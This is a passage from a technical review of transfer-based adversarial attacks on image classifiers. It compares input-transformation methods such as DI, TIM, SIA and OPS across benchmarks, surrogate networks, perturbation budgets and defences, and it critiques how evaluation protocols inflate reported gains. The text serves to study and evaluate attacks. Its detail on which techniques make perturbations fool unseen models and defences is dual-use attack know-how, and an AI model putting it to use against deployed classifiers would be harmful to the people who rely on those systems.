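As in the earlier comparison of FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, 1,000 adversarial images were made on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and tested on seven unseen standard networks (three convolutional, four transformers or close relatives) and five defences. The transformations use MI-FGSM as their base by default, so subtracting the MI-FGSM score gives the gain. Wang and colleagues fixed the number of steps but not the number of copies per step, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

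Of the five defences, AT is the adversarially trained network, and RS (randomised smoothing) classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The other three, HGD, NRP and DiffPure, try to remove the perturbation before the image reaches a classifier. HGD and NRP use networks trained to do this, and DiffPure uses a diffusion model, which adds noise to the image and then removes it.

### Gains by target family

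The table gives the average gain over MI-FGSM, in percentage points, for ten of the attacks, including two not mentioned earlier. DeCoWA bends the image with elastic warps, and L2T learns which transformations to combine at each step.

| Attack | 3 convolutional networks | 4 transformer-type networks | 5 defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIM | −1.7 | −4.3 | +6.2 |
| SIM | +12.7 | +15.4 | +5.0 |
| DI | +15.2 | +17.7 | +6.5 |
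| Admix | +25.5 | +27.8 | +10.1 |
| SSM | +36.5 | +44.9 | +21.6 |
| SIA | +40.5 | +51.4 | +20.1 |
| L2T | +43.8 | +56.7 | +27.7 |
| BSR | +44.8 | +54.2 | +22.7 |
| DeCoWA | +47.3 | +47.7 | +29.0 |
| OPS | +49.1 | +72.0 | +50.4 |

The gains from these attacks extend beyond the surrogate's own family. SIA's gain is about 40 points on convolutional targets and about 51 on transformers, but it should be smaller on transformers if SIA worked only by finding features that convolutional networks share. Every other attack in the table except TIM also has a larger gain on transformers, although for DeCoWA the difference is negligible.

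Whether the transformations work better on transformers depends on how the gain is measured, because the two families start from different success rates. MI-FGSM alone already fools the three convolutional networks 49.6% of the time, so no attack can gain more than 50.4 points there. On the transformers it starts at 22.8%, so the maximum gain is 77.2 points. SIA gains more points on the transformers, but it achieves 80% of the possible gain on the convolutional networks and only 67% on the transformers. The gains are nearly equal when measured by the odds of success (successes divided by failures), which SIA multiplies by about 9 on the convolutional networks and about 10 on the transformers.

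The ceiling also hides differences between attacks. The success rates of L2T, BSR, DeCoWA and OPS are within about 5 points of one another on the convolutional networks, where all four exceed 93%, but are spread over 24 points on the transformers. A benchmark with only convolutional targets would have made OPS look marginally better than DeCoWA.

The family averages also hide some variation. SIA gains 35.5 points on ViT, the plainest transformer of the four, and 60.3 on Visformer, which uses convolutional layers before its attention layers. This difference looks like an effect of the surrogate's architecture, but OPS doesn't show the same pattern. It gains 76.1 points on ViT, more than on any of the other three. Perhaps SIA's block-wise changes leave more features specific to ResNet-50 in the perturbation, or perhaps OPS averages over enough copies to remove them, but four targets are too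 few to tell.

TIM is an exception to nearly all the patterns above. It leaves success on VGG-16 unchanged, adds 1.5 points on Inception-v3 and 0.8 on ViT, and lowers success on the other four standard networks, by as much as 9.1 points on Swin. A success rate near 50% on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the two small increases could easily be due to chance, but the loss on Swin probably isn't. Against the defences, however, TIM raises success by 19.0 points for DiffPure, 7.5 for HGD and 5.1 for RS.

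The likely reason is that TIM blurs the gradient, which leaves the perturbation with little fine detail. Adding noise to an image or denoising it destroys fine detail first, so a smoother perturbation is more likely to survive. If this is right, TIM's gain depends less on the target's architecture than on how the image is processed before classification. DI shows the opposite pattern, with large gains on the standard networks and only 1.4 points on RS.

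### How much of a defended score comes from the attack

On the adversarially trained network, SIA scores 44.0% and OPS 60.9%, compared with 40.6% for MI-FGSM. FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM score nearly the same, so most of that 40.6% is probably the network's error on unaltered images, which sets a minimum for every attack's score.

The benchmark's tables don't list that error rate, but the scores suggest it is somewhat under 40%. The lowest score on this network from any untargeted attack in the benchmark is 38.4%, and weak attacks of quite different kinds cluster between 39% and 41%. The estimate is only an inference, because every attack may cause a few errors, and a perturbation can occasionally turn a wrong answer into a right one.

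If the network misclassifies 38.4% of the images without any attack, and still gets those same images wrong under every attack, then MI-FGSM fools it on 3.6% of the remaining images, SIA on 9.1% and OPS on 36.5%. The defence therefore holds against OPS on nearly two-thirds of the images the network could originally classify, although OPS's overall rate of 60.9% makes it look as if the defence fails more often than it holds.

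The floor affects scores much more than gains, because subtracting one score from another cancels it. SIA's gain on AT is 3.4 points over all images and would be 5.5 points over the images the network classified correctly. Either way, adversarial training blocks nearly all of the improvement SIA makes elsewhere. The pattern is similar on RS, where I-FGSM scores 26.2%, MI-FGSM 27.4% and SIA 32.1%.

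On HGD, by contrast, SIA gains 61.6 points, more than on any of the seven standard networks. The average gain across the five defences is 20.1 points, but this describes none of them especially well, because SIA barely helps on two and gains far more on HGD than on NRP (16.4) or DiffPure (14.5). The gain seems to depend on the kind of defence. A denoiser passes any perturbation it misses to the classifier behind it, while an adversarially trained network uses different features from a standard one.

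### What goes into the average

The printed averages understate the gains of untargeted attacks because they include the surrogate, ResNet-50, which leaves almost no room for improvement. SIA averages 71.1% and MI-FGSM averages 38.3%, a difference of 32.8 points. Without ResNet-50, the difference is 35.6 points.

The choice of targets matters more. STM, which mixes the image with a restyled version of itself, has a higher printed average than SIA, 73.0% against 71.1%, but SIA is ahead on the seven unseen standard networks, 81.0% to 79.3%. STM's overall average is higher because five of the thirteen columns are defences, and it does better on all of them. With two defences instead of five, SIA could have come out ahead. Two attacks with nearly equal averages can also differ widely on a single target. DeCoWA averages 74.4% and BSR 74.0%, but BSR fools PiT 79.9% of the time and DeCoWA only 63.9%.

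This means that no single transformation is best even when the surrogate is always ResNet-50, though it doesn't make the table's measurements unreliable.

### Targeted attacks change the order

Wang and colleagues also ran targeted attacks for 300 steps from the same ResNet-50. L2T had the highest average, 56.6%. OPS, which had 91.2% in the untargeted table, fell to 37.7%. The Everywhere Attack, which plants the target category in many small regions of the image, reached 41.3%, the best of four transformations designed for targeted attacks.

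The reversal is larger on the seven unseen standard networks, where OPS beats L2T in the untargeted test, 96.5% to 85.5%, but trails it in the targeted test, 23.7% to 77.6%. OPS's overall targeted score of 37.7% comes mainly from the defences, where it averages 47.9% and L2T averages 18.5%.

Those defence scores are odd because OPS succeeds 45.2% of the time on the adversarially trained network, more often than on any of the seven standard networks, while none of the other eight attacks exceeds 0.2% on that network. Wang and colleagues do not explain the result. A perturbation that visibly resembles the chosen category might fool a robust network more easily than an ordinary one, but an error in the set-up could also produce a gap this large, and someone should rerun the test before building on it.

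A network's ordinary mistakes rarely match one chosen label out of 1,000, so they add almost nothing to targeted scores. The other attacks score near zero in the targeted test, yet the same network "fails" on 40% of images in the untargeted one. This difference fits the idea that most of the 40% are ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't prove it, since targeted attacks are harder in any case.

The surrogate's column also distorts the targeted averages much more. SU, an attack that optimises an image together with a random crop of it, averages 10.8%. It fools the surrogate, ResNet-50, every time, which contributes 7.7 of those 10.8 points. Over the other twelve networks, SU averages 3.4%.

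Wang and colleagues write that transformations designed for targeted attacks generally outperform untargeted ones, but their printed averages show the opposite, with 20.7% for the four designed for targeted attacks and 31.9% for the five borrowed from untargeted work. The table also has no MI-FGSM baseline, so it ranks the attacks without showing how much any transformation gains.

### An earlier benchmark with four kinds of target

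Two benchmarks from 2023 used several surrogates each. Their attack rankings are outdated because they predate or omit most of the stronger transformations above, but their designs still help to interpret the 2026 results.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023), Yu, Gu and colleagues tested 12 attacks on 18 targets, using seven surrogates. The surrogates were four convolutional networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3) and three transformers (ViT-B/16, DeiT-B/16 and Swin-B). They argued that earlier papers had mostly tested transfer between convolutional networks, which share architectural biases. Their targets therefore included four spiking networks, whose units fire discrete pulses instead of passing on continuous values, and three dynamic networks, as well as four convolutional networks and seven transformers. The dynamic networks first classify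 a shrunken version of the picture and process patches of the picture only if confidence in that result is low.

The budget was again 16/255, with 5,000 images. The base attack was PGD, which is closely related to I-FGSM and has no momentum, run for 40 steps. Yu and colleagues counted only images that had already fooled the surrogate. This makes no practical difference to the comparisons below, because PGD and the two transformations they tested, DI and TI (the same attack as TIM), fooled the surrogate almost every time. The table shows the average gain over PGD from two of the seven surrogates, on targets common to both.

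| Targets | DI from ResNet-50 | DI from ViT-B/16 | TI from ResNet-50 | TI from ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 convolutional | +34.4 | +24.4 | −5.2 | −0.6 |
| 6 transformers | +6.3 | +34.4 | +1.1 | −11.2 |
| 4 spiking | +21.1 | +17.1 | +2.7 | −2.1 |
| 3 dynamic | +15.1 | +15.0 | +17.6 | +7.3 |

TI's results resemble those in the 2026 benchmark. TI has little effect on transfer to standard networks or reduces it, but it improves transfer to the dynamic networks, which start by shrinking the image. Shrinking removes fine detail, as denoising does, so both benchmarks fit the explanation that TI's smooth perturbations survive processing that other perturbations don't.

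DI's results are harder to reconcile. From ResNet-50, its gain falls from 34.4 points on convolutional networks to 6.3 on transformers. In the 2026 benchmark, also from ResNet-50 and with the same budget, DI gained slightly more on transformers than on convolutional networks. Different base attacks explain some of this. Wang and colleagues added DI to MI-FGSM, and the original DI experiments showed larger gains with momentum than without. The benchmarks also used different transformers. On those where DI gained 6.3 points, PGD alone had an average success rate of only 3.4%, so few images may have been close to being misclassified.

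Another possible reason is that the two groups used different ResNet-50 weights. Wang and colleagues note that the torchvision library, a common source of trained networks, now distributes ResNet weights made more robust by stronger data augmentation during training, and they recommend using these. The plain MI-FGSM scores are consistent with such a change. The 2023 and 2026 benchmarks report similar scores on VGG-16 (62.0% and 57.9%) but not on a ViT (6.2% and 14.5%). If the weights did differ, results labelled "from ResNet-50" come from more than one surrogate.

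Changing the target also changed the ranking of attacks. With either ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, DI beats momentum on all the unseen transformers but loses to it on all four spiking networks. Of two attacks that modify how ResNet-50's gradient is computed, LinBP is better on VGG-16 (91.5% to 85.4%) and SGM is better on a small ViT (21.6% to 15.2%). Yu and colleagues list several more reversals, some of which come from changing the surrogate rather than the target.

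The paper also proposes stricter scores. One counts how many of the 18 networks an image fools, including its surrogate. From ResNet-50, DI raises this count from 4.2 to 7.0, so a typical DI image fools about six networks besides its surrogate. Another is the percentage of images that fool all 18 networks. The highest result is 5.56% (278 of 5,000 images), for DI on ViT-B/16. This is very low, but it contradicts the abstract's claim that no single adversarial image transfers to every model.

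### Why more targets can't replace more surrogates

A benchmark with one surrogate measures one slice of a larger grid. Write the gain of transformation $T$ from surrogate $s$ to target $t$ as

$$D_T(s,t)=\mu_T+a_T(s)+b_T(t)+c_T(s,t).$$

Here $\mu_T$ is the transformation's average gain over all pairs, $a_T(s)$ is how far its average gain with surrogate $s$ is above or below $\mu_T$, $b_T(t)$ is the same difference for target $t$, and $c_T(s,t)$ is the remaining part of the gain, specific to the pair. Each of the last three terms averages to zero over the networks it depends on.

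With a fixed surrogate $s_0$, averaging over more and more targets removes $b$ and $c$, leaving $\mu_T+a_T(s_0)$. The two parts always appear together. When the benchmark compares transformations $A$ and $B$, it therefore estimates

$$(\mu_A-\mu_B)+\left(a_A(s_0)-a_B(s_0)\right).$$

The first bracket is a general advantage, and the second is an advantage from ResNet-50 only. Adding targets gives a more precise estimate of their sum but doesn't separate the two. So Wang and colleagues' table can show that SIA's gain from ResNet-50 extends to transformers and mostly disappears against adversarially trained models. It can't show whether SIA would still beat Admix, or improve transfer at all, from another surrogate.

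The other 2023 benchmark has some of the data on how large the second bracket can be. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, built TA-Bench, in which ten networks take turns as the surrogate and the other nine serve as targets. Five are convolutional (ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception-v3, EfficientNetV2-M and ConvNeXt-B), four are transformers (ViT-B, DeiT-B, BEiT-B and Swin-B), and one, MLP-Mixer-B, uses neither convolution nor attention. The perturbation budget is 8/255, half the usual one. TA-Bench reports the targets' accuracy under attack. Every target classified all 5,000 original images correctly, so an attack's success rate is 100% minus that accuracy.

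Li and colleagues tested combinations of transformations with one altered copy per step, which keeps the number of gradients equal. The best combination on average uses DI, random shifts, random noise and the removal of random patches of the perturbation. It outperforms the same momentum attack without transformations from all ten surrogates, by between 31.6 points (Inception-v3) and 54.3 points (ViT-B). The random shifts are the original form of TI, and Li and colleagues found that they work better than the shortcut of blurring the gradient. TIM's poor results in the other benchmarks may therefore be partly due to the shortcut.

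They chose this combination for its results on those ten networks, so the choice of method may be overfitted to them. A second set of 15 targets, which played no part in the choice, gives a partial check. Compared with plain I-FGSM, the combination (including its momentum) raises average success by 49.2 points on the original networks and 40.7 on the new ones, so most of the gain remains. Some of the drop may come from overfitting, and some from the several larger transformers in the new set.

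The gain from any single transformation is less stable. Brightness scaling, the transformation behind SIM, improves on I-FGSM from all ten surrogates when used alone, by 1.5 to 5.8 points. Adding it to the best combination lowers success from seven surrogates and raises it from three. Success falls by 7.2 points from ResNet-50 and rises by 9.0 from EfficientNetV2-M, differences too large to be noise with 5,000 images. Researchers who tested only one of these two surrogates would have reached the opposite conclusion about adding scaling from those who tested only the other. Li and colleagues suspect that so many changes at once make the picture too unlike an ordinary image. If so, EfficientNetV2-M tolerates more distortion than ResNet-50. They also used each transformation's default settings, and tuning might shrink the disagreement.

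The same thing happens with FIA and NAA, which attack a network's internal features instead of transforming the input. With I-FGSM as the base, FIA transfers better from ResNet-50 and VGG-19, and NAA transfers better from the other eight surrogates. A test that used only ResNet-50, the usual surrogate, would therefore favor FIA, even though NAA transfers better from most of the ten.

TA-Bench's findings on adversarially trained targets are consistent with the 2026 results. Li and colleagues attacked three such networks from all ten surrogates, and the best combination lowered the networks' average accuracy only from 96.3% to 94.7%. The weak effect on robust targets is therefore not limited to ResNet-50, at least at this smaller budget.

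All ten surrogates had ordinary training, but Li and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Replacing I-FGSM with the full combination raised the attack success rate on the nine standard targets from 52.5% to 57.0%, compared with a rise from 12.2% to 64.3% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

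## How much of a reported gain comes from the test protocol

Papers that introduce a new transformation often give it more gradients per step than the transformations they compare it with. In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues gave every combination of transformations the same number. Tests also differ in step size, pretrained weights and which images they count, so part of a reported gain may come from the test rather than the transformation.

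### Comparing attacks of the same kind

Researchers often present a new attack by adding it to an old one. *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) criticises this "A+B vs. B" design and recommends testing A against B directly. Its example is the Admix paper, which compared Admix plus SIM's brightness scaling with SIM alone. That comparison can show whether mixing in a second photograph helps an attack that already scales brightness, but not whether mixing is a better transformation than scaling. The combined attack also computes 15 gradients per step, compared with SIM's five.

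Zhao and colleagues tallied the comparisons in the papers that introduced 23 attacks. Only ten of those papers tested their attack one-to-one against another of the same category. None of the five papers on input transformations did (DI, TIM, SIM, Admix and VT, which averages gradients over copies with random noise), although DI came first and had no earlier attack to compare with. Zhao and colleagues also object that Admix, SIM and VT, which use several copies per step, were compared with DI and TIM, which use only one. The tally must therefore exclude some direct comparisons, perhaps because the numbers of copies were unequal.

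A year later, in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the five attacks with equal numbers of copies. They reduced each attack to its core idea, so Admix mixed images but didn't scale them. From Inception-v3 to ResNet-50, VT with 20 copies succeeded on 68.6% of images and DI with one copy on 65.4%. With 20 copies, DI overtook VT and reached 76.5%, a gain of 11.1 points from the extra copies alone.

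DI, the oldest of the five attacks, generally performed best, and Admix did poorly. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DI beat Admix on each of four standard targets, by 10.4 to 16.4 points. The pattern was similar with three other surrogates, although all four surrogates were ordinary convolutional networks.

The February 2026 benchmark has the opposite result from the same surrogate architecture. Admix beats DI on all seven unseen standard networks, by 10.2 points on average. Unequal copies probably explain some of the reversal, but the benchmark also differed in using the full Admix, with scaling, and in adding momentum to both attacks. Since momentum already averages DI's random draws across steps, extra copies may help DI less there than in the 2023 tests.

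Zhao and colleagues explain DI's lead by the diversity of its copies, which they measure as the average change in the model's score for its top category. The change is 0.23 for DI, 0.0017 for TIM, 0.00039 for SIM, 0.000091 for VT and −0.035 for Admix. This fits DI's first place but little else. Admix ranks last only because its change is negative, and by size it ranks second. VT has a smaller change than SIM but transfers better from ResNet-50 to all four standard targets. The average change is also a poor measure of diversity, because large increases and decreases in the score can cancel out.

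### Counting gradient evaluations

Nearly all the computation in these attacks goes into gradients, and each altered copy needs its own gradient. The table lists the attacks with reported copy counts. The SSA figure is the ensemble size Jiang and Chen give, and the OPS figure is roughly the number of copies at which its success levelled off in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

| Attack | Gradients per step | Gradients in ten steps |
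|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 10 |
| DI | 1 | 10 |
| TIM (blurred gradient) | 1 | 10 |
| SIM | 5 | 50 |
| Admix | 15 | 150 |
| SSA | 20 | 200 |
| OPS | about 400 | about 4,000 |

An input-transformation attack can use several hundred times as much compute as the MI-FGSM baseline it is compared with. Using more transformed copies of each image can produce a large gain by itself, as it did for OPS on ViT.

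The benchmark by Wang and colleagues gives each attack's settings in its code library rather than in the paper, but it includes a useful multi-copy baseline, the diversity ensemble method (DEM). DEM is a version of DI that averages gradients over several copies of the image, each resized by a different factor. Its average over the benchmark's thirteen networks, including the surrogate, is 68.1%, compared with 49.6% for DI. Of the fifteen later transformation attacks in the table, seven have a lower average than DEM and one, AITL, has the same. Wang and colleagues attribute this to papers leaving related baselines out of their tests.

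DEM looks stronger still on the seven unseen standard networks, where it averages 76.4% and beats nine of the fifteen later attacks. The six that do better are SIA, STM, DeCoWA, BSR, L2T and OPS. The choice of baseline changes the size of their advantage enormously:

| Attack | Average success (%) | Lead over MI-FGSM | Lead over DEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEM | 76.4 | +42.1 | – |
| SIA | 81.0 | +46.7 | +4.6 |
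| L2T | 85.5 | +51.2 | +9.1 |
| OPS | 96.5 | +62.2 | +20.1 |

Resizing several copies of the input is thus enough to get about nine-tenths of SIA's gain from this surrogate. Some of DEM's lead over DI may come from its range of resizing factors rather than the number of copies, but neither is a new kind of transformation. OPS leads DEM by much more, but it may also use far more gradients, and the benchmark can't show how much of its lead comes from them.

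An attack can transfer well without image transformations in the usual sense. MEF, which the benchmark classifies as a gradient-based attack, samples points near the current image and looks for a region where the loss stays high. Its average success rate on the same seven networks is 86.7%, higher than that of every transformation attack except OPS. So most of the improvement over MI-FGSM doesn't require resizing or shuffling, at least when ResNet-50 is the surrogate. This favours the explanation that averaging gradients from several nearby inputs cancels noise, but MEF does more than average gradients, and this comparison doesn't control for compute either.

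Even when attacks are compared using the same number of transformed copies, the tester must still choose how many steps to run. Zhao and colleagues ran attacks for up to 100 steps and found that momentum attacks converge within ten, after which further steps can reduce transfer. Other kinds of attack haven't converged by then, so the usual ten steps suit momentum attacks and may understate how well the others transfer. Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of steps, which would show whether an attack was stopped before it converged or run so long that its transfer fell.

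### Transformations that a program learns or selects

The protocol can also favour attacks that learn which transformations to use. If the learning uses the networks from the final test, the attack relies on information about its targets that a transfer attack isn't supposed to have.

AITL trains a neural network to choose a combination of transformations for each image. This selector was trained on eleven networks and the attack was tested on different ones, so the selector did not learn directly from the targets. It still learned from many more networks than rival attacks, which use a single surrogate. If some of the eleven belong to the same families as the targets, it may also have learned what works on those families. Despite this extra training, AITL has the same average in the benchmark as DEM, which has no selector to train.

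L2T learns during the attack and needs only the surrogate, so this learning doesn't require separate training and test networks. But designers choose the candidate transformations and other settings beforehand, often by seeing what transfers, so the separation still matters for those choices.

OPS has no learned selector, but it has several settings, including the number of copies. Choosing that number from Guo and colleagues' results uses their target networks as validation data. This probably does little harm, since a different set of targets would be unlikely to favour few copies. Choosing which alterations to combine is riskier. Keeping selection separate from testing would require choosing the alterations on one set of networks and reporting results on another.

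Retests by other researchers are the best available check on reported gains. In the benchmark, two attacks with learned components lose nearly all their advantage. ATTA, which trains a network to imitate the most damaging transformations, gains 3.2 points over MI-FGSM on the seven unseen standard networks. LPM, which searches for a mask that hides the regions its surrogate relies on, gains 2.4 points. Either overfitting to the original test networks or a difference in implementation could produce such small gains.

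### The same attack under different settings

Jiang and Chen ran MI-FGSM in two software libraries, torchattacks and TransferAttack. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Swin-B as the target, the success rate was 68.6% in torchattacks and 42.2% in TransferAttack. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the rates were 40.9% and 23.9%. They point to the libraries' different defaults for number of steps, step size and image pre-processing, but don't isolate which is responsible. Because of the gap, they advise readers to compare only differences within one table.

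The measured effect of adding an input transformation also depends on the set-up. With the ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, adding DI to MI-FGSM raised success on Swin-B by 13.2 points in the torchattacks run and by 0.2 points in the TransferAttack run. With the robust ResNet-50, it lowered success by 13.1 and 1.7 points, respectively. The signs agree, but a researcher who had only the TransferAttack results could reasonably have concluded that DI makes little difference with either surrogate.

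The results of the TransferAttack run also differ from those of the February 2026 benchmark, which is by the group that maintains TransferAttack. Both used a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a Swin transformer as the target.

| Attack | Success on Swin in the benchmark (%) | Success on Swin-B in Jiang and Chen's run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 28.1 | 23.9 |
| DI | 45.3 | 24.1 |
| Admix | 58.2 | 25.6 |
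| SSA | 75.7 | 22.9 |
| SIA | 83.6 | 25.2 |
| BSR | 84.7 | 25.5 |

MI-FGSM scores about the same in the benchmark and the other run, so the target can't simply be much harder to fool in one of them. SIA gains 55.5 points over MI-FGSM in the benchmark but only 1.3 points in the other run. Using fewer copies per step would weaken most of these attacks, and there is some evidence for this. In a separate experiment with 20 draws per step, which Jiang and Chen describe as stronger than the library's default, SSA reached 73.8% from the ordinary ResNet-50 to Swin-B. But fewer copies can't explain the result for DI, which uses only one. Some other setting must have suppressed DI's gain, and until someone finds it, neither column is a reliable estimate of what these transformations add.

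Step size is one possible source of a reported gain, because larger steps can use more of an attack's budget. At the benchmark's 1.6/255, a pixel needs all ten steps in the same direction to reach the full budget, but at the 2/255 that Jiang and Chen use in their main experiments, eight are enough. Larger steps therefore push more pixels to the limit and increase the total change to the image, even though the stated budget is identical. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that, among attacks with the same limit per pixel, those that make a larger total change transfer better.

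OPS from a standard ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255, fools ViT on 90.6% of images in the benchmark, but it fools a ViT-B on only 65.0% in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, a July 2026 study that also used TransferAttack. On Swin the rates are 96.3% and 67.2%. The July study counts only images that all the networks classified correctly before the attack, but this explains little of the gap. In the benchmark, ViT's error rate is only 7.5% even after I-FGSM, so it can have misclassified few images beforehand. Different pretrained weights or different versions of the targets are more likely causes. Different weights may also explain why the 2023 and 2026 benchmarks disagree about DI.

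The choice of images affects scores far more when the target is adversarially trained. Zhao and colleagues chose 5,000 images that four ordinary convolutional networks all classify correctly, but an adversarially trained network misclassified 22.2% of them without any attack. The reported success rates against that network were 22.1% for PGD and 22.9% for DI, so almost all of each score is the network's own error. This also supports the earlier inference that ordinary mistakes account for most of the 40% error rate on the benchmark's adversarially trained target.

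The file format can also affect the results. Attacks produce fractional pixel values, and Wang and colleagues note that several studies test these without saving the image first. Saving as PNG rounds each value to a whole number, and JPEG compression alters the image further. They recommend saving images before testing because a real attacker would usually have to.

### Does a budget of 16/255 overstate transfer?

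The July 2026 study challenges the most common protocol, an untargeted attack with a budget of 16/255, on the grounds that a perturbation this large may damage the content of the picture and make many networks fail even if they share no particular weakness. To test this, the team made images on a standard ResNet-50 with PGD and six more elaborate attacks, including OPS, then tried them on a ConvNeXt-B, a ViT-B and a Swin-B, all with ordinary training. The attacks started from 500 images that every network under comparison classified correctly.

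| Protocol | PGD, average success (%) | OPS, average success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 16/255 | 6.2 | 71.9 |
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 2.8 | 14.3 |
| Targeted, 16/255 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Targeted, 4/255 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

OPS had the highest average of the seven attacks under all four protocols. Its lead over PGD fell from 65.7 points to 11.5 when the perturbation budget shrank to 4/255, although OPS still fooled its surrogate 96.4% of the time. Whether a transformation improves transfer by tens of points therefore depends on the budget.

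The difference may not measure damage to the picture. A smaller budget weakens every attack, including one that exploits a weakness all the networks share, so success would fall whether or not the attack works by damaging the picture. PGD has the same limit of 16/255 and reaches only 6.2%, so a perturbation of up to that size doesn't fool these networks by itself. But PGD may use less of the budget than OPS, so the comparison doesn't rule out damage.

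The targeted results are more informative because random damage to an image would rarely produce the chosen label. OPS produces it on 11.7% of images and PGD on none, so at least part of OPS's gain must come from a direction that the surrogate and the target models share. Targeted attacks are also harder in general, so 11.7% is closer to a lower limit on genuine transfer than an estimate of it.

TA-Bench's best combination of transformations still gained more than 30 points from every surrogate at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Large gains therefore don't require 16/255, although they may be mostly gone by 4/255.

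*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also tests plain PGD with different surrogates. At 16/255, PGD from the standard ResNet-50 fools ConvNeXt-B on 8.8% of images and ViT-B on 3.0%. The same attack fools them on 68.0% and 71.4% when the surrogate is an adversarially trained Swin-B. OPS, the most effective transformation attack from ResNet-50, reaches 83.4% and 65.0%, so changing the surrogate improved transfer about as much as switching from PGD to OPS.

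When surrogates and targets are all adversarially trained, OPS has practically no advantage over PGD. In tests of four such classifiers against one another at 4/255, transfer success averaged 5.8% for PGD and 5.9% for OPS, whereas OPS led by 11.5 points at the same budget when the surrogate was the standard ResNet-50. OPS was also much weaker on the surrogates themselves, fooling the robust ResNet-50 on 13.4% of images, compared with 32.2% for PGD.

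## What happens when the surrogate is changed

A benchmark with one surrogate can't show how much of a transformation's gain is general and how much is specific to that surrogate. Jiang and Chen therefore changed the surrogate while keeping the attack and the targets fixed. They ran MI-FGSM, with or without DI, for ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 16/255. They never used a network as both surrogate and target in the same measurement, and their published scripts stop if the two overlap.

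### One architecture, two kinds of training

The main comparison uses two ResNet-50s, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training against perturbations of up to 4/255. Jiang and Chen attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs on each, either without DI or with DI at every step. They tested the resulting images on two convolutional networks (Inception-v3 and ConvNeXt-B) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-B), all with ordinary training. The success rates below are calculated over all images.

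| Target | Standard surrogate: without DI → with DI (%) | Gain | Robust surrogate: without DI → with DI (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 51.9 → 66.5 | +14.6 | 86.0 → 80.9 | −5.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.9 → 49.2 | +14.3 | 82.3 → 75.5 | −6.8 |
| Swin-B | 40.9 → 54.1 | +13.2 | 68.6 → 55.5 | −13.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 48.3 → 64.6 | +16.3 | 66.9 → 50.7 | −16.2 |
| Average | 44.0 → 58.6 | +14.6 | 76.0 → 65.7 | −10.3 |

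DI improves transfer to all four targets when the surrogate is the standard network, but reduces it to all four when the surrogate is the robust one. Both surrogates have the same architecture and were used to attack the same photographs, so the reversal almost certainly comes from the difference in their training.

The robust surrogate starts at 76.0%, so it can gain at most 24 points. That limit can shrink a gain towards zero but can't make it negative. Jiang and Chen also ran the attack with a budget of 4/255, where the two surrogates start almost level, at 32.5% for the standard one and 34.9% for the robust one. DI still raised the standard surrogate's success by 14.6 points and lowered the robust surrogate's by 2.9.

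The effects are also too large to be sampling error. When Jiang and Chen counted only the images that each target classified correctly before the attack, all eight 95% intervals excluded zero. When they treated the four targets as a sample of possible targets, the interval was +16.7 to +19.1 points for the standard surrogate and −16.9 to −7.2 for the robust one. The harm with the robust surrogate occurs on all four targets, but its size varies a lot between them.

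These figures come from the strongest setting of DI, which transforms the image at every step. At the original probability of 0.5, DI improves transfer from the standard surrogate by 14.1 points, compared with 18.0 at the strongest setting, and reduces transfer from the robust surrogate by 4.6 points, compared with 12.3. These results again include only images that the targets classified correctly. The original setting therefore provides most of the benefit with less than half of the harm.

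DI changed success rates in the same directions for targeted attacks, although the rates were tiny. It raised the standard surrogate's success rate on Swin-B from 0.2% to 0.7% and lowered the robust surrogate's from 2.7% to 1.8%.

Even with DI, the robust ResNet-50 is a better surrogate than the standard one, fooling the four targets 65.7% of the time compared with 58.6%. It is unclear whether DI makes the robust surrogate's perturbations transfer less well or only slows the attack down. Robust networks are harder to fool, and with random resizing, ten steps may be too few. A longer attack might recover some of the lost transfer, but Jiang and Chen's main experiments stop at ten steps, and their tables give success rates on the targets but not on the surrogate.

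### Standard surrogates beyond ResNet-50

Jiang and Chen tested their theoretical prediction on seven surrogates, and their results also show how widely DI's gain holds. They applied DI with probability 0.8. They counted only images that both the surrogate and the target classified correctly, which makes the gains somewhat larger than they would be over all images.

| Surrogate | Architecture | Training | DI's gain | 95% interval |
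|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | transformer | standard | +23.3 | +21.3 to +25.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | standard | +16.2 | +14.8 to +17.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | convolutional | standard | +14.2 | +12.7 to +15.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | standard | +13.2 | +11.6 to +15.0 |
| Inception-v3 | convolutional | standard | +9.8 | +8.4 to +11.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | adversarial | −2.2 | −3.2 to −1.2 |
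| ViT-B with convolutional first layers | transformer | adversarial | −0.8 | −1.7 to +0.2 |

DI clearly improves transfer from six standard surrogates, counting ResNet-50, which is good evidence that its gain is general among standard ImageNet networks. The size of the gain depends on the surrogate, which matters when reading a paper that tests only one. Testing only from Swin-B would show more than twice the improvement of testing only from Inception-v3.

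The choice of surrogate seems to matter more than whether it is a transformer or a convolutional network. The gains from Swin-B and ViT-B/16, both transformers, differ by ten points, while those from ViT-B/16 and DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, differ by one. But two transformers are too few to compare the families. The set of targets also varies slightly between surrogates, because four of the five standard surrogates are also targets and none is tested against itself.

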